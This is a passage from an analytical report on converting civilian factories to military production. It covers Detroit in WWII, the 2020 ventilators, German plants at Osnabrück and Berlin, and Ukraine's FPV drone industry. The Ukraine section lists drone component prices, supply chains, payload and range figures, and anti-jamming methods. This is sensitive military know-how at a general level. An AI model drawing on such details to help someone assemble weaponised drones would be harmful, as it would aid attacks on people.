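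Plants run by the car industry built 47,203 tanks during the war. The Detroit Tank Arsenal and a new plant run by General Motors' Fisher Body division built 35,371 of these, or 75 per cent. Most of the others were light tanks that Cadillac built around its own car engines in its existing Detroit plant. A car plant could evidently make tanks if they were light enough and designed to suit the plant.

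The 75 per cent figure also overstates the new plants' contribution. Wanek notes that the Arsenal gradually became a final assembly centre for components from other sites. A tank that left a new building could contain parts from dozens of old ones, and a count of finished tanks leaves out the older plants' work. The same is true of aircraft and engines.

Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant near Ypsilanti in Michigan, was the slowest of the large projects. In March 1942 Wilson offered it as evidence that Knudsen's approach was working, and said it would soon reach quantity production. It completed its first bombers only that autumn, about 18 months after construction began, and reached its peak in 1944. By comparison, Chrysler had its first tank after about seven months.

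Ford had little choice but to put up a new building, since a four-engined bomber would not fit through an ordinary car plant. But making tooling for a very large number of parts, training a new workforce and coping with repeated design changes held up production longer than construction did. A suitable existing building would have saved only the construction time.

Britain had tried the same arrangement earlier. From 1936 its government paid for "shadow factories", new plants that car makers such as Austin and Rover ran to produce aircraft and engines, so it too used the industry's managers before its factories. The results were mixed. The shadow factory at Castle Bromwich, under the car maker Lord Nuffield, had delivered no Spitfires by May 1940, almost two years after construction began, and the government transferred it to the aircraft firm Vickers. Britain later converted much more existing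 capacity. According to the Office for Emergency Management, factories that planners had not originally counted on proved able to make 75 per cent of aircraft parts and 62 per cent of engine parts. The Office also reports that British car plants were easier to convert than American ones because they made fewer cars and had bought fewer single-purpose machines.

### What the car companies contributed

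The American record suggests that the car companies' engineers, managers and suppliers moved to war work more readily than their buildings and machines did. Chrysler had never made a tank, but its staff could plan a tank factory, order the equipment and organise the work. According to Clark, the industry's general approach in 1941 was to supply the organisation and engineering for new plants designed for war production. Geschelin, writing as the old plants were converting, also called production know-how the industry's major contribution.

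The supplier network was at least as important. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's defence contracts. The Office for Emergency Management describes a motor company that had an order for 20-millimetre automatic guns and did only 7 per cent of the work in its own plant. Smaller firms did the rest, often on general-purpose machines that needed little new tooling. The motor company's main job was to divide the gun into parts, find firms to make them and make sure the parts fitted together.

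After Pearl Harbor the car makers also began to share patents and production methods through the Automotive Council for War Production. This was close to the pooling they had rejected when Reuther proposed it, but they controlled the council themselves and the union had no vote.

This conclusion has limits, because at Castle Bromwich experienced car managers failed at aircraft work even in a new factory. Buildings and machines also mattered a great deal for some products. Car plants used theirs directly to make trucks, jeeps, the Cadillac tanks and many of the parts that went to the large assembly plants.

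Government policy also affected the result. While car production was allowed to continue, the companies' machines were busy making cars, but their engineers and managers could be spared for new plants. If the government had cut car production in 1940, more of the old machines would probably have gone into war work, and the 38 per cent would have been higher. The figure would probably not have reached Reuther's 85 per cent unless the army had wanted little except trucks.

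## Car plants converted since 2020

In spring 2020, General Motors set up ventilator production at an electronics plant in Indiana and delivered the first machines within a month. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, took about a year and a half to start making shell bodies at one of its car-parts plants. Volkswagen decided in 2024 to stop making cars at Osnabrück, in north-west Germany. Two years later, the plant has a provisional buyer and a defence partner but is still making cars.

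These conversions are far smaller than Detroit's in 1942, and some were for ventilators rather than weapons. But the causes of their delays are easier to identify, because their dates are fairly well known and most involve a single plant and a single product.

### The ventilators of 2020

General Motors announced on 20 March 2020 that it would work with Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle that already made a portable ventilator. General Motors chose a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, that made electronic parts for cars. On 8 April the US Department of Health and Human Services signed a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. The first ventilators went to hospitals in the Chicago area in mid-April, and General Motors finished the order around the end of August.

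Ford and GE Healthcare chose a much simpler ventilator, which ran on compressed gas and needed no electricity. Its designer, a small Florida firm called Airon, had been making about three a day. On 30 March Ford said it would start building the ventilator at its Rawsonville parts plant in Michigan in the week of 20 April and would reach 50,000 by 4 July. Airon would have needed 45 years to make that many at its existing rate. The government's contract was worth $336 million, about $6,700 a ventilator, and set a deadline of 13 July. The two companies finished at the end of August, six or seven weeks late.

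Neither plant used much car-making machinery. Workers assembled parts from outside suppliers on new lines and tested the results on new equipment. The plants contributed floor space, a trained workforce and managers who knew how to lay out an assembly line. General Motors' purchasing staff may have mattered more than any of these, because Ventec's standard machine had about 700 parts and its usual suppliers could not make nearly enough of them.

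The car companies had also just closed their North American plants because of the pandemic. Their workers were available, and the companies lost no car sales by making something else, so they did not face the conflict that delayed conversion in 1941.

Much of the speed came from using a proven design. Ventec's standard machine combined a ventilator with four other devices, including an oxygen concentrator and a suction pump. For Kokomo, Ventec offered a ventilator-only version, which had fewer parts to buy and assemble. The US Food and Drug Administration had also begun granting emergency authorisations in March, so approval was much faster than usual.

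Britain tried both new and existing ventilator designs. Dyson, the vacuum-cleaner company, designed a ventilator from scratch in March 2020 and received a provisional government order for 10,000. By late April the government no longer needed them, and Dyson delivered none. A consortium that included Ford and McLaren built machines based on equipment from two established medical firms, and delivered more than 13,000 by early July. This isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because demand fell before Dyson could show how well its machine worked, but nearly all the ventilators that arrived in time were based on established products.

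The first deliveries probably came within four weeks because the design already existed, and the quantity was probably due to the car companies. General Motors would have spent months on design and testing without Ventec, which on its own would have gone on making at most a few hundred machines a month. Ford's ventilator had the simplest design but was the least useful, because it lacked settings that doctors wanted for the most severe Covid cases.

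### Osnabrück without an order

Rheinmetall was the first arms maker to show interest in Osnabrück. In March 2025 its chief executive, Armin Papperger, called the plant very suitable and said that moving into an existing site would cost less than building a new one (Fortune, 2025). But he also told investors that the company would have to remove most of the interior and install heavy-duty cranes, according to Brussels Signal's *Rheinmetall mulls converting German VW facility into military vehicle production site* (2025). The wartime president of General Motors had said something similar about starting with blank space.

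Daily Sabah's *Rheinmetall boss tags VW plant as fit for military production* (2025), a Reuters report, says Papperger would want substantial orders, for example for the Lynx infantry fighting vehicle, before investing in a new location. He also said that tank factories need floors that can bear the load.

Rheinmetall had planned to build six-wheeled armoured vehicles at Osnabrück, but the orders for them did not come. On 13 March 2026 a spokesman said the company needed no more capacity for these vehicles and would expand its Kassel plant for eight-wheeled ones, according to Brussels Signal's *VW may convert car factory into Israeli Iron Dome production site*.

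A decision in Berlin three months earlier had probably weakened the case for Osnabrück. Defence24's *Germany closer to producing the Finnish transporter. Agreement signed* reports that in December 2025 the German parliament's budget committee approved buying a Finnish six-wheeled vehicle, made by Patria, to replace the Fuchs, which Rheinmetall helps to build. Patria's German partners are already defence companies.

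The size of that order also shows why it is hard to fill a car plant with military work. Germany ordered 349 of the Finnish vehicles, for delivery by mid-2029. Osnabrück, a plant in decline, will still build around 10,000 cars in 2026, according to a GlobalData forecast in Just Auto. An armoured vehicle takes far more work than a car, so the gap in working hours is smaller than the gap in units, but even a large national order for one type of vehicle would have occupied only part of the site.

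### The plan with Rafael

Within two weeks of Rheinmetall's withdrawal, the Financial Times reported that Volkswagen was talking to Rafael, the Israeli state-owned company behind the Iron Dome air defence system. Defense News' *Volkswagen in talks to make Iron Dome parts* (2026) lists the proposed products as heavy transport trucks, launch units and power generators. Rafael would make the interceptor missiles at a separate German site because the missiles need specialised handling. Production at Osnabrück could begin within 12 to 18 months if the works council agreed.

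UNITED24 Media's *Volkswagen to Shift From Cars to Missile Defense* quotes an unnamed source close to the plan, who said the switch was "quite easy" and needed very little new investment. Papperger had expected refitting the same building to be costly. Both could be right, since a generator or a launcher on a truck needs much less crane capacity than an armoured hull. But the source had an interest in making the plan sound cheap, and nobody has published a budget.

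A Volkswagen spokesperson said that weapons production by Volkswagen AG remained ruled out, according to DW's *Is VW eyeing Iron Dome parts production at German plant?* (2026). Any deal therefore needed a new owner for the factory. The Qatar Investment Authority, which holds about 17 per cent of Volkswagen's votes, had also resisted a partnership with Rafael, an Israeli arms company. The National suggests that selling the factory to a third party may have overcome this objection.

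The buyer is Aurelius Capital, an investment company in Tel Aviv. Amann and Steitz report in *Volkswagen finds defence future for German plant amid major overhaul* that on 7 September 2026 Aurelius and the state of Lower Saxony signed a statement of intent to take over the plant, with Aurelius as majority owner. They add that later projects could include converting Volkswagen's Amarok pick-up trucks into military vehicles, and that the Polish firm WB Group could do the same with trucks from MAN, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Converting trucks would be much closer to the plant's present work than making launchers.

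The published agreement is vaguer than the press reports. Volkswagen's *Setting the course for the future of the Osnabrück site* refers to the "potential manufacture of systems and components" for air defence. It does not mention Iron Dome or launchers, and gives no volumes or delivery dates. The sale still needs final contracts, approval by the companies' boards and regulatory reviews.

The price is not public either, as trend's *VW-Werk wird Rüstungsstandort* (2026) notes. In July Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Verkauf für 1 Euro?* reported that the factory might be sold for a symbolic euro, while the state's share would probably cost far more. If so, Volkswagen puts very little value on owning the buildings and machines, which would fit the steep discounts on second-hand aerospace equipment in the 1990s. But the price would also reflect the buyer's cost of employing the 1,400 workers it takes on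 until there is something to make.

As of autumn 2026, Osnabrück has produced no military equipment. Globes' *German Iron Dome parts production to begin in 2027* relays a report that the work will start in 2027. If the 12 to 18 months began with the September agreement, output would start between September 2027 and March 2028. But the plant will keep building the T-Roc cabriolet until September 2027, according to Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung's *Pantisano für Vergesellschaftung von VW-Werk in Osnabrück*. If the new owners can't start refitting until then, the same estimate would put the start of output in late 2028 or early 2029, roughly four years after Volkswagen decided to end car production there. The search for a buyer and a product took almost two of those years.

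### Shell bodies in Berlin

Rheinmetall's conversion of a car-parts plant in Berlin is the best European case, because the plant has an actual military product and is apparently already making it. At the end of February 2025 the company said it would switch two of its automotive plants, in Berlin and Neuss, mostly to defence work. The Berlin plant, which traded as Pierburg, had made valves, pumps and flaps for cars for decades. It now makes the steel bodies of artillery shells, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Granaten statt Autoteile*.

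DW's *Berlin factory at center of German militarization debate* (March 2026) reported that most of the 350 workers at Rheinmetall's Berlin plant would switch to making shells that summer. Production began on schedule, according to Head Topics' *Rheinmetall Waffenfabrik Berlin*, which gives a figure of 120,000 shell bodies for the site. Head Topics is a news aggregator and does not say what period the figure covers, so it is only a rough guide to the plant's capacity. Rheinmetall has not published how many shell bodies the plant has delivered or what the conversion cost.

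Rheinmetall took roughly 16 to 18 months to go from announcement to first output, even though it already owned the plant, employed the workers, knew how to make shells and had a very large order from the German government. The Osnabrück plant has none of these advantages, though its product may be simpler. The 12 to 18 months reported for Osnabrück looks optimistic unless the first job is something like fitting out trucks.

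Lorries take the empty shell bodies from Berlin to Unterlüß in Lower Saxony, where Rheinmetall fills them with explosive, according to *Geschosse gut geschützt*, a report in junge Welt, a left-wing daily that opposes the Berlin plant. Rheinmetall told reporters that it needed no permit from the district because there is no explosive on the Berlin site. The factory stands opposite a primary school in a dense part of the city, where a filling plant would be out of the question.

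It is unknown how much of the old machinery makes shells. The complete shell is about 90 centimetres long and weighs 45 kilograms, whereas most car valves and pumps fit in one hand. Machines built for such small parts can seldom hold or cut a heavy steel forging, so Rheinmetall probably had to install large lathes and handling equipment. The operators would still have known how to machine metal to a tolerance and measure the result.

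Rheinmetall broke ground on a new ammunition factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, in August 2025. The conversion in Berlin was therefore no faster than building a new factory, although the two periods are not quite comparable. Unterlüß is an old Rheinmetall site with its own firing range, the company had finished much of the planning before work began, and it may have given Unterlüß priority. The equipment, rather than the building, probably determined how long each project took, as with Packard's rebuilt engine plant and Ford's new one in 1941.

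### Görlitz, Gifhorn and Le Mans

In February 2025, the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over Alstom's railway carriage factory in Görlitz, on the Polish border. KNDS planned to make assemblies for the Leopard 2 tank and the Puma infantry fighting vehicle, and modules for the Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle. It expected to keep about half of the 700 or so workers. A carriage works has long halls, strong cranes and welders used to big structures, so it suits armoured vehicles better than a car body shop does. KNDS also already had orders for all three vehicles, which may be why its agreement went through while Rheinmetall's talks at Osnabrück failed.

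Continental, a car-parts maker, let workers move to the arms industry but did not convert their factory. In June 2024 Rheinmetall said it would offer jobs at Unterlüß to up to 100 people from Continental's plant at Gifhorn, which was due to close. Gifhorn is within commuting distance of Unterlüß. The scheme is very small, but it let Rheinmetall recruit the workers it wanted without buying the plant.

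Renault's project is closer to what car factories are good at. In January 2026 the company confirmed that it would help the French defence firm Turgis Gaillard produce a drone for the French government. The reported target was up to 600 a month at Renault's Le Mans plant, which makes chassis parts. Making that many drones would at least require the kind of repeated assembly that Renault's engineers plan every day. The target does not show how many drones Renault has delivered.

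Several other cases are only statements of interest. KNDS has looked at Mercedes-Benz's van plant in Ludwigsfelde, according to newmobility.news' *VW swaps cabriolets for air defence to save German factory* (2026). DW's report on the Berlin factory claims that hundreds of German factories have been quietly switching to military production, but names only that one. Some of the others may be suppliers that have taken on a few defence orders alongside their usual work, which is a much smaller change than converting a plant.

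### Machines, floor space or people

The table compares the four plants for which there is some kind of schedule.

| Plant | Decision to first output | Delivered | Planned | Made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokomo | About 4 weeks | 30,000 ventilators | Complete | Most parts |
| Rawsonville | About 3 weeks planned | 50,000 ventilators | Complete | Most parts |
| Berlin | About 16 to 18 months | No published count | 120,000 shell bodies, period unclear | Explosive filling |
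| Osnabrück | 12 to 18 months claimed | None | Trucks, launchers and generators, number unknown | Interceptor missiles |

The four plants offer little evidence that car-making machines are valuable for other work. The assembly lines at Kokomo and Rawsonville were new. Papperger wanted to strip the Osnabrück plant, and the product in Berlin is too big for most of the old equipment. The Amarok and MAN projects might use more of the equipment at Osnabrück, since they start from vehicles that the car industry already makes. However, no company has published a list of the machines it kept, so this assessment is based on the products and on what managers chose to mention.

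Managers mention people far more often. Aurelius's managing director said the experience, precise processes and well-coordinated teams at Osnabrück could not be built from scratch. He said this in the press release announcing the deal, so it probably includes some flattery. But Rheinmetall's offer to the Gifhorn workers, which involved real jobs, also suggests that managers value the workforce.

Osnabrück's staff may be unusually adaptable. Volkswagen describes the site as a centre for small-series production and special vehicles, so its workers are used to changing products and to jobs too small to automate. This experience suits defence orders, which rarely reach the volumes of a car plant. Workers at a large factory that makes one popular model with hundreds of robots would have less of it, although the factory would have more machinery.

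A converted factory keeps only some of the approvals it needs for weapons work. It already has permission for industrial use, a power connection and road access, which was enough for making shell bodies in Berlin. Weapons work also requires security clearances for staff, which are tied to individuals rather than to a site. Hans Christoph Atzpodien, head of the German defence industry's association, told DW that car workers often have the right qualifications but that the authorities issue clearances far too slowly for a rapid transfer. Paolo Surico, an economist at London Business School, made a similar point about the permits companies need.

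Workers can also refuse. The works council at Osnabrück had to approve the conversion, and one of the people behind the Rafael plan described taking part as an individual decision. In Berlin, most of the resistance has come from neighbours and peace groups, while officials of the metalworkers' union IG Metall are divided. One official told DW that the question was existential for the workforce because the alternative was unemployment.

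If skilled workers are a plant's main attraction, delay makes the plant less attractive, because they leave. In March 2026 Osnabrück had around 2,300 employees, and an insider said the aim was to save everybody. By September the workforce was 1,800, and the works council expected the new plan to keep just under 1,400 of them. Daniela Cavallo, who chairs Volkswagen's group works council, put the number more cautiously at over 1,200. Some of the fall may come from different ways of counting, but toolmakers who have found other jobs are unlikely to come back, even if the plant still has its presses in 2028.

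## How Ukraine builds weapons from civilian drone and electronics parts

Ukraine's drone makers have produced millions of weapons with very little heavy machinery. Their main product is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. Racing pilots already flew drones this way (Euromaidan Press, 2024). Ukrainian soldiers mostly use these drones as one-way weapons, with an explosive charge attached.

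Volkswagen had a plant at Osnabrück that needed work, but Ukraine's drone makers had no such plant and bought parts from the civilian drone trade. They could do this because a racing drone's motor can also turn the propeller on a weapon. The motor's manufacturer doesn't have to change its machines or even know about the new use. This counts as conversion because the suppliers served civilian production, but most of them are in China, outside the Ukrainian government's control.

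### What an FPV drone contains

An FPV drone's frame holds four motors, one for each propeller. The flight controller, a small circuit board, uses the pilot's commands and readings from motion sensors to work out how fast each motor should turn. Speed controllers then supply each motor with the right current. The drone also needs a receiver for the pilot's commands, a camera, and a transmitter to send back the video.

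The prices in the table come from *List of recommended components for a 7-inch kamikaze drone*, an undated shopping list by Ukrainian volunteers for people building drones at home. The 7 inches refers to the propeller diameter. The last column draws on *Building the Arsenal*, a study of drone supply chains by the Ukrainian research centre Snake Island Institute and the country's defence industry council.

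| Part | Retail price | Civilian use | What Ukraine still imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | $32–33 | Racing and hobby drones | Carbon-fibre sheet |
| Four motors | $62–121 | Racing and hobby drones | Most motors, and the magnets for local ones |
| Flight and speed controllers | $61 | Hobby aircraft | Chips and most bare circuit boards |
| Video transmitter and antenna | $56–80 | Racing drones | Chips and many antennas |
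| Camera | $23–41, or $70 for night use | Racing drones | Lenses and sensors |
| Radio receiver | $16–31 | Model aircraft | Chips |
| Propellers and battery straps | About $9 | Hobby drones | Some finished parts |
| Battery | $51–84 | Power tools, laptops, electric vehicles | Cells |

The volunteers' total was $293 without a battery and $377 with one. DroneXL's *Ukrainian volunteers scale up DIY drone production* (2024) gives a similar figure, about $300, for drones that volunteers built in their flats. These prices exclude the pilot's goggles and hand controller, and the warhead. Hobby shops don't sell warheads, and the explosive for them has to come from the munitions industry.

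Factory prices are similar. For *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production*, Koval (2026) interviewed Valerii Zarubin, a co-founder of the Ukrainian company BlueBird Tech, which sells a 10-inch drone for about $360. That is close to what a volunteer paid in shops for the parts of a smaller, 7-inch drone. The savings from buying parts in bulk seem to have covered labour and rent.

Zarubin said that American 10-inch drones cost around $5,000. He said they cost more because American makers avoid Chinese parts, take higher profit margins and develop drones more slowly under heavier regulation. He competes with these companies, but the prices of individual parts support his point about Chinese parts. In *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) found a popular Chinese set of flight and speed controllers on sale in Ukraine for $70. A set that met American rules against Chinese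 parts cost about $180.

### From ordered parts to the front

Assembly is quick compared with the wait for parts. Zarubin said Chinese suppliers take one to three months to make what he orders, and they stop work around the Chinese New Year. Shipping bulky items such as batteries by sea adds about three months, so the total wait can reach half a year. Chinese firms cannot legally deal with Ukraine directly, so the orders go through companies in Europe or the United States.

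The manufacturer pays for all this in advance, often with private loans at 2 to 7 per cent a month. Zarubin gave the example of a batch of drones that cost $500 each to make. If the manufacturer borrowed the full amount for six months, simple interest would add $60 to $210 to the cost of each drone, more than the price of some of its parts.

Once the parts arrive, the work is mostly hand soldering, according to AviationNews.eu's *Inside the Making of a Modern FPV Drone* (2025). Workers connect the electronics, load the software and calibrate the motion sensors. Makers also test new designs in flight. A reporter for OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) watched Oleksii Babenko, head of the company Vyriy, fly one in a field.

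None of this needs a large hall, which would be dangerous because Russia could bomb it. BlueBird spreads its work over dozens of sites with 30 to 50 people each. Finding and fitting out a site takes three to four months, about half as long as refitting a car plant. But each site needs its own managers, inspectors and stores, which raises costs.

New models also need government approval, which involves technical documents and tests. Approval seems to be fairly quick. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day.

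Combat units can then choose drones on a state-run online marketplace. Drones in stock take an average of nine days to arrive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). That figure excludes the months of waiting for parts before a drone is built.

How long production takes therefore depends mainly on when the parts arrive, and faster soldering would save little time. Redesigning the drone to accept whatever parts are available can help more. DroneLife (2026) reports that Ukrainian developers increasingly design drones so that they can swap cameras, radios and sensors as supplies change.

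### Capacity, contracts and deliveries

Ukrainian officials publish figures for what the industry could make, what the state has ordered and what the army has received. News reports often describe all three as production. For example, TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that the industry can make that many a year. The table lists drones built and drones delivered separately, and its figures for 2026 are plans.

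| Year | Drones of all types | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 built | Several thousand built |
| 2023 | 800,000 built | About 600,000 built |
| 2024 | 2.2 million built | About 1.2 million delivered |
| 2025 | At least 4 million built | 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | More than 7 million planned | 8–9 million planned, according to a serviceman |

The totals for all types since 2023 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The figure for 2022 is Snake Island Institute's estimate and probably leaves out a lot of volunteer work, so the jump to 2023 may be smaller than it looks. Ukraine relied on imports in 2022, buying about 530,000 drones abroad, 97 per cent of them Chinese.

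The 2025 figure for FPV drones comes from Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) quotes him as saying that this was nearly 2.5 times the 2024 number, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. Bukvy's *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones* gives a comparable number for drones of all types, apparently also for 2024, with 1.28 million delivered out of roughly 1.6 million under contract.

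Money seems to have limited Ukraine's output of FPV drones in 2025 more than factory capacity did. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, while the army had received 3 million in 2025. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, in a second study for the Snake Island Institute, write that manufacturers could make more if they had more orders. Companies have an interest in overstating their capacity, and the 8 million figure holds only if they can get the parts. But in the institute's survey of 30 manufacturers, only five named limited production capacity as a problem, while 11 named the cost of components.

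In the first half of 2026, Ukraine signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $8 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). FPV drones were the largest category. Ihor Fedirko, the head of the defence industry council, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* (2026) that by April deliveries had already passed 92 per cent of the previous year's total. If he meant FPV drones, that is nearly 2.8 million.

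According to the latest official statement, from 11 October 2026, 5.5 times as many drones were under contract as in the same period of 2025, and deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) wrongly describes the rise in deliveries as a rise in production. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If those arrived evenly over the year, a 3.7-fold increase would mean nearly 7 million deliveries by early October 2026. The true figure is probably lower, since 2025 deliveries were likely concentrated late in the year.

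The plan for 8 to 9 million FPV drones comes from Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament. It exceeds the ministry's plan for drones of every type, which Wall (2026) also reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*. It is also hard to reconcile with the independent estimates in TechRadar's *Ukraine wants to be the biggest drone and robot producer worldwide*, which put the industry on track for only 5 or 6 million drones in 2026. A total of 6 to 8 million seems a reasonable guess for the year, but nobody outside the government has published an audited count.

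Estimates of the number of drone makers also depend on definitions. Snake Island Institute counted 7 domestic drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Savchii and colleagues give several dozen for 2022 and over 900 now, but they include makers of land and sea drones. More than 160 companies, from large factories to small teams, make FPV drones, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

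Some of the suppliers are older civilian businesses. The Snake Island Institute found that established makers of plastic and aluminium goods had often started making frames, while new defence companies concentrated on other parts. These are conversions in the ordinary sense, though far smaller than the ones in Detroit.

### Why output rose so fast

FPV drones appeared at the front in large numbers in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Volunteers could start making the drones almost at once. One volunteer in DroneXL's report was a business analyst who assembled them in the evenings. A new shell factory would have needed forges, large lathes and an explosives plant before it produced anything.

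The civilian parts Ukraine uses in its drones were already made in large quantities. Tollast estimates that China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components. One Chinese factory was making about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 drones, when a Ukrainian company tried to buy its entire output. Ukraine's heavier bomber drones also had a civilian supply chain because their designers started from crop-spraying machines.

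In 2023, Ukraine's parliament removed value added tax and customs duties from imported drones and components. Cities could also return part of the income tax they collected to military units, which spent it on drones. Recorded imports of drone components rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024.

Those customs figures must leave out a large part of the trade. Spread over the 2.2 million drones that Ukraine built in 2024, $135.5 million is about $62 per drone, while the volunteers' parts cost around $300 per drone. Ukrainian makers supplied some of the difference, and customs officers record batteries separately. Imports of lithium-ion cells and packs rose from 11.7 million pieces in 2022 to 55.9 million in 2024. Many other parts probably arrived as ordinary electronics or in private parcels.

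Drone makers could also change their designs without stopping production. Design changes to the B-24 bomber had forced Ford into long retooling. Making an FPV drone requires hardly any special tooling, so a change often means ordering a different radio and loading new software. According to Savchii and colleagues, military workshops replace video transmitters and test other controllers every week in response to Russian jamming. The Snake Island Institute says companies that make their own flight controllers can try a change at the front within days, whereas an imported replacement would take weeks or months.

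Civilian software made this easier. Tollast describes how Ukrainians modified ExpressLRS, an open-source program for radio control, to use more frequencies and so avoid jamming. They did not have to ask the supplier for permission or wait for an update.

### Chinese restrictions and their effects

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for camera drones, stopped selling to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. The price of its Mavic 3 on the Ukrainian market rose from about $2,600 to $2,900. From September 2023, the Chinese government required exporters to get licences for items such as drone engines, thermal imagers and radio equipment. A year later, it extended the controls to flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, which are most of the parts the volunteers buy. In April 2025, it added licences for several rare earths and some of the magnets used in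 motors.

Ukrainian producers reported in early 2024 that flight controllers were very hard to get and that some components had tripled in price. In Snake Island Institute's survey, 12 of the 30 manufacturers complained of delays from China, and seven complained of customs and logistics restrictions. Babenko, whose company buys through other countries, estimated that doing so added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price, and he considered the delays more serious.

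Ukraine built nearly twice as many drones in 2025 as in 2024, which doesn't support the institute's description of the September 2024 controls as effectively cutting off supply. So far the restrictions have delayed parts and sometimes made them more expensive, but they have not stopped the industry from growing. China has not tried to enforce a complete embargo, but a licensing system lets it tighten supply whenever it wants.

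Customs data show that China's share of Ukraine's component imports by value fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, when most of the rest came from the European Union. These figures probably overstate the fall in Ukraine's dependence on China, because many European suppliers are intermediaries for Chinese goods, as Zarubin's account shows. In the survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported Chinese components. About three-quarters said they would stop if they could find competitive alternatives.

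Ukraine also still depends on complete Chinese drones for some tasks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine doubles multicopter drone procurement in early 2026* (2026) reports that the army was still testing replacements for the DJI Mavic, which it uses mainly for reconnaissance.

### What Ukraine can make for itself

When the drone boom began, Ukraine had almost no component manufacturers, according to Militarnyi. Its companies now make frames, propellers, motors, circuit boards, cameras and radios. More than 85 per cent of the firms surveyed by the Snake Island Institute built their own frames and hulls or bought them in Ukraine.

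In 2025 Vyriy handed over 1,000 drones that it called all-Ukrainian. Militarnyi's *First Fully Ukrainian FPV Drone Assembled in Ukraine* had earlier described a 10-inch sample made only from Ukrainian components. OODA Loop's *Ukraine Is Making FPV Drones Without Chinese Parts And At Lower Cost* says that the batch undercut Chinese prices. Competition between local suppliers has helped lower prices, and Isegoria's *“All-Ukrainian” FPV drones?* cites a fall of about 50 per cent in the average price of locally made parts over two years.

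These claims are true only of the finished components. According to Snake Island Institute, Vyriy still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. The magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth metal that gives a light motor enough turning force to lift a drone. Ordinary ferrite magnets are cheap but much too weak. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's neodymium magnets, and an expert told Tollast that buying them elsewhere would cost ten times as much.

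Ukraine had no producer of small drone motors in 2023. The company Motor-G began mass production in December 2024 and by the following autumn was making almost 100,000 motors a month. That is enough for 25,000 drones, or about 6 per cent of the 400,000 a month that the government wants. Motor-G still imports its magnets, copper wire and winding machines, largely from China.

Local battery makers depend less on China because they buy cells from suppliers such as Samsung in South Korea and Molicel in Taiwan. They assemble these into packs at prices comparable to those of foreign packs. Ukraine cannot make the cells itself because it has neither the materials nor the chemical plants. Similarly, its electronics companies can solder components onto boards but cannot make chips. One chip, which overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, comes only from China.

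Tax rules have made local production harder. The 2023 exemption covers finished components but not the materials used to make them, so a Ukrainian company pays tax on imported magnets while its competitor imports complete motors tax-free.

### Quality, jamming and range

Quality was poor in the early years and is still uneven. Hobby speed controllers often failed under combat loads, and pilots had to cut flights short when cheap batteries lost voltage in the cold. The volunteers warn in their list that frames from Chinese online shops are not always well cut. Manufacturers have since improved many of these parts, but they still lack equipment. Antenna makers, for example, have few proper test chambers and use improvised ones.

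According to Tollast, about 30 per cent of FPV flights typically succeed, and far fewer do with poorly trained pilots. The rest fail because of jamming, bad weather, faulty equipment or pilot error. Destroying a tank usually takes more than ten drones. In July 2025 it reportedly took 60 drones to stop a Russian tank covered in a cage and chain mail.

Even using 60 drones against one vehicle may have been cheaper than firing a missile. At $360 each, the drones would cost $21,600, compared with $250,000 for a long-range anti-tank missile such as the Israeli Spike NLOS. But the drone figure leaves out the warheads, the pilots and their training, and the time it took to fly 60 missions.

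Some drones use the best defence against jamming, a fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight and carries the video and the pilot's commands. Ukrainian firms now make spools that hold 25 to 30 kilometres of cable, but the fibre is another material they import from China. Ukrainians trying to buy it there say Russian customers have outbid them after the seller had accepted their offer.

A small drone can lift only a limited weight, so a heavier payload generally means a shorter range. In the volunteers' list, one battery would carry a load of 600 to 1,000 grams for 7 to 12 kilometres, while a lighter battery would carry 1.5 kilograms for only 3 or 4. Bigger models can carry more and fly farther. According to a manufacturer's figures in the Kyiv Independent, its 10-inch drone has a maximum payload of 4 kilograms and a maximum range of 15 kilometres, and its heaviest model has maximums of 10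 kilograms and 30 kilometres. Even 10 kilograms is less than a quarter of the weight of one of Rheinmetall's artillery shells.

Because a drone can be guided onto its target, its small charge can do more damage than a shell that misses. Ukrainian officials credit FPV drones with about 60 per cent of Russian losses in 2025, though they have good reason to promote the weapon. But artillery can keep firing in weather that grounds drones, and missiles can reach bridges and air bases far behind the front. Tollast concludes that drones do not currently replace conventional firepower.

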